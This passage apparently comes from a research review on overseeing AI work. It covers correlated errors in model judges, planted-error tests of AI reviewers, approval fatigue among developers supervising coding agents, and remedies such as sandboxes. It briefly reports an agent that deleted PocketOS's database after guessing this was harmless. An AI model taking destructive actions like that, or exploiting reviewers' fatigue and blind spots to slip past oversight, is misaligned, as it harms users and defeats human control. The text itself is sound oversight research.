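The most worrying result is that the nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Users rarely know beforehand which judge is best, though, so a panel may still be safer than one model chosen blindly.

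Kohli estimates that human panels would be worth between four and six votes. Part of that advantage comes from using the annotators' own majority to define the right answer, which means they can never all be wrong together. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence for a human second reader, finding that a person and a model make less correlated errors than two models do.

Choosing models from different companies helps, but it is unclear how much. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports average error correlations of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though together they outperformed each individual judge. Extra votes from the same model help even less. In *When the Judge Changes,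 So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, more accurate models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them on different designs. A model that grades other models' answers therefore overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it shares the error. Goel and colleagues found the same trend, and also found that these judges favour models similar to themselves. One exception is *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tested 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like the others', and the pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker models.

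Planted errors test a reviewer more directly because the experimenter knows what there is to find. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as one paper's deleted statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Such omissions are easy to miss because the remaining text can be correct.

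Pooling several systems caught 22 errors that the best one missed, and Litvak considers this a big help. But the systems' misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by all eleven listed systems would have been well below one. Some errors must have been much harder than others for every system.

Pooling also gives people more to check. The eleven systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or 360 per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of the rate for a single checker. People examined 316 problems that the checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 83% of them. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors.

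The share of errors caught depends heavily on the reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two reviewers built on open models found less than 3% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, the field they were tuned for. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors. These figures don't show what share of natural errors a system would catch, because nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones.

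A second reader adds more if it has information the first one lacked. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring when a panel of model judges tends to miss the same false claims, and checking the panel's risky approvals against sources. Tests can provide this kind of information for software, but only about the behaviour they cover. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

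### The reviewer gets tired

Fatigue describes the errors of people reviewing a model's work better than it describes the model's own errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, the person stops reading the requests closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. The paper bases its argument on other research, and some of its evidence for lost skill is self-reported or concerns older kinds of automation.

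The argument about attention fits the vigilance experiments described earlier. It also means that a more accurate model can be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who hasn't found an error all morning has little reason to expect one.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, but the survey can't confirm that. Its sample also doesn't represent developers in general.

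Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Repeated approvals are therefore weak evidence that someone trusts an action. Software that uses them to learn what to approve automatically could permanently allow actions that a tired person approved out of habit.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

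Mitchell and colleagues collect many possible remedies and recommend combining several. The table lists some of them with their likely costs.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first | They are less likely to adopt the model's answer | Slower, and users may dislike it |
| Related actions come up for review together | Fewer interruptions, and the purpose is clearer | Some harm may be done before the review |
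| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | People review while they are alert | More staff time, and handovers can lose information |
| Regular practice without AI | People keep the skill to judge the work | The practice itself is slower work |
| Planted errors | They measure whether the reviewer is still catching errors | Employers could use the results to monitor staff |
| Audits of past approvals | They reveal errors that reviewers tend to miss | Too late to prevent the damage |

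Another remedy is to ask users for approval less often. A sandbox is a closed-off area in which an agent can work without affecting anything else. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut approval requests in its programming tool by 84%. This protects the user only if someone has set up the sandbox's boundary correctly.

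*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a proposal from Microsoft to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This would let reviewers focus on the requests that need their attention, but the agent can refer uncertain actions only if it recognises its own uncertainty. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had guessed the deletion was harmless. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every deletion outside the sandbox, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

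Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a supervisor plants 20 errors in a batch of work, and the reviewer catches 12 of them along with 30 real ones. That 60% catch rate implies about 50 real errors in total, so about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be between about 36% and 81%, which puts the total between 37 and 83. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, more real errors will remain than estimated. The supervisor also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any the reviewer missed.
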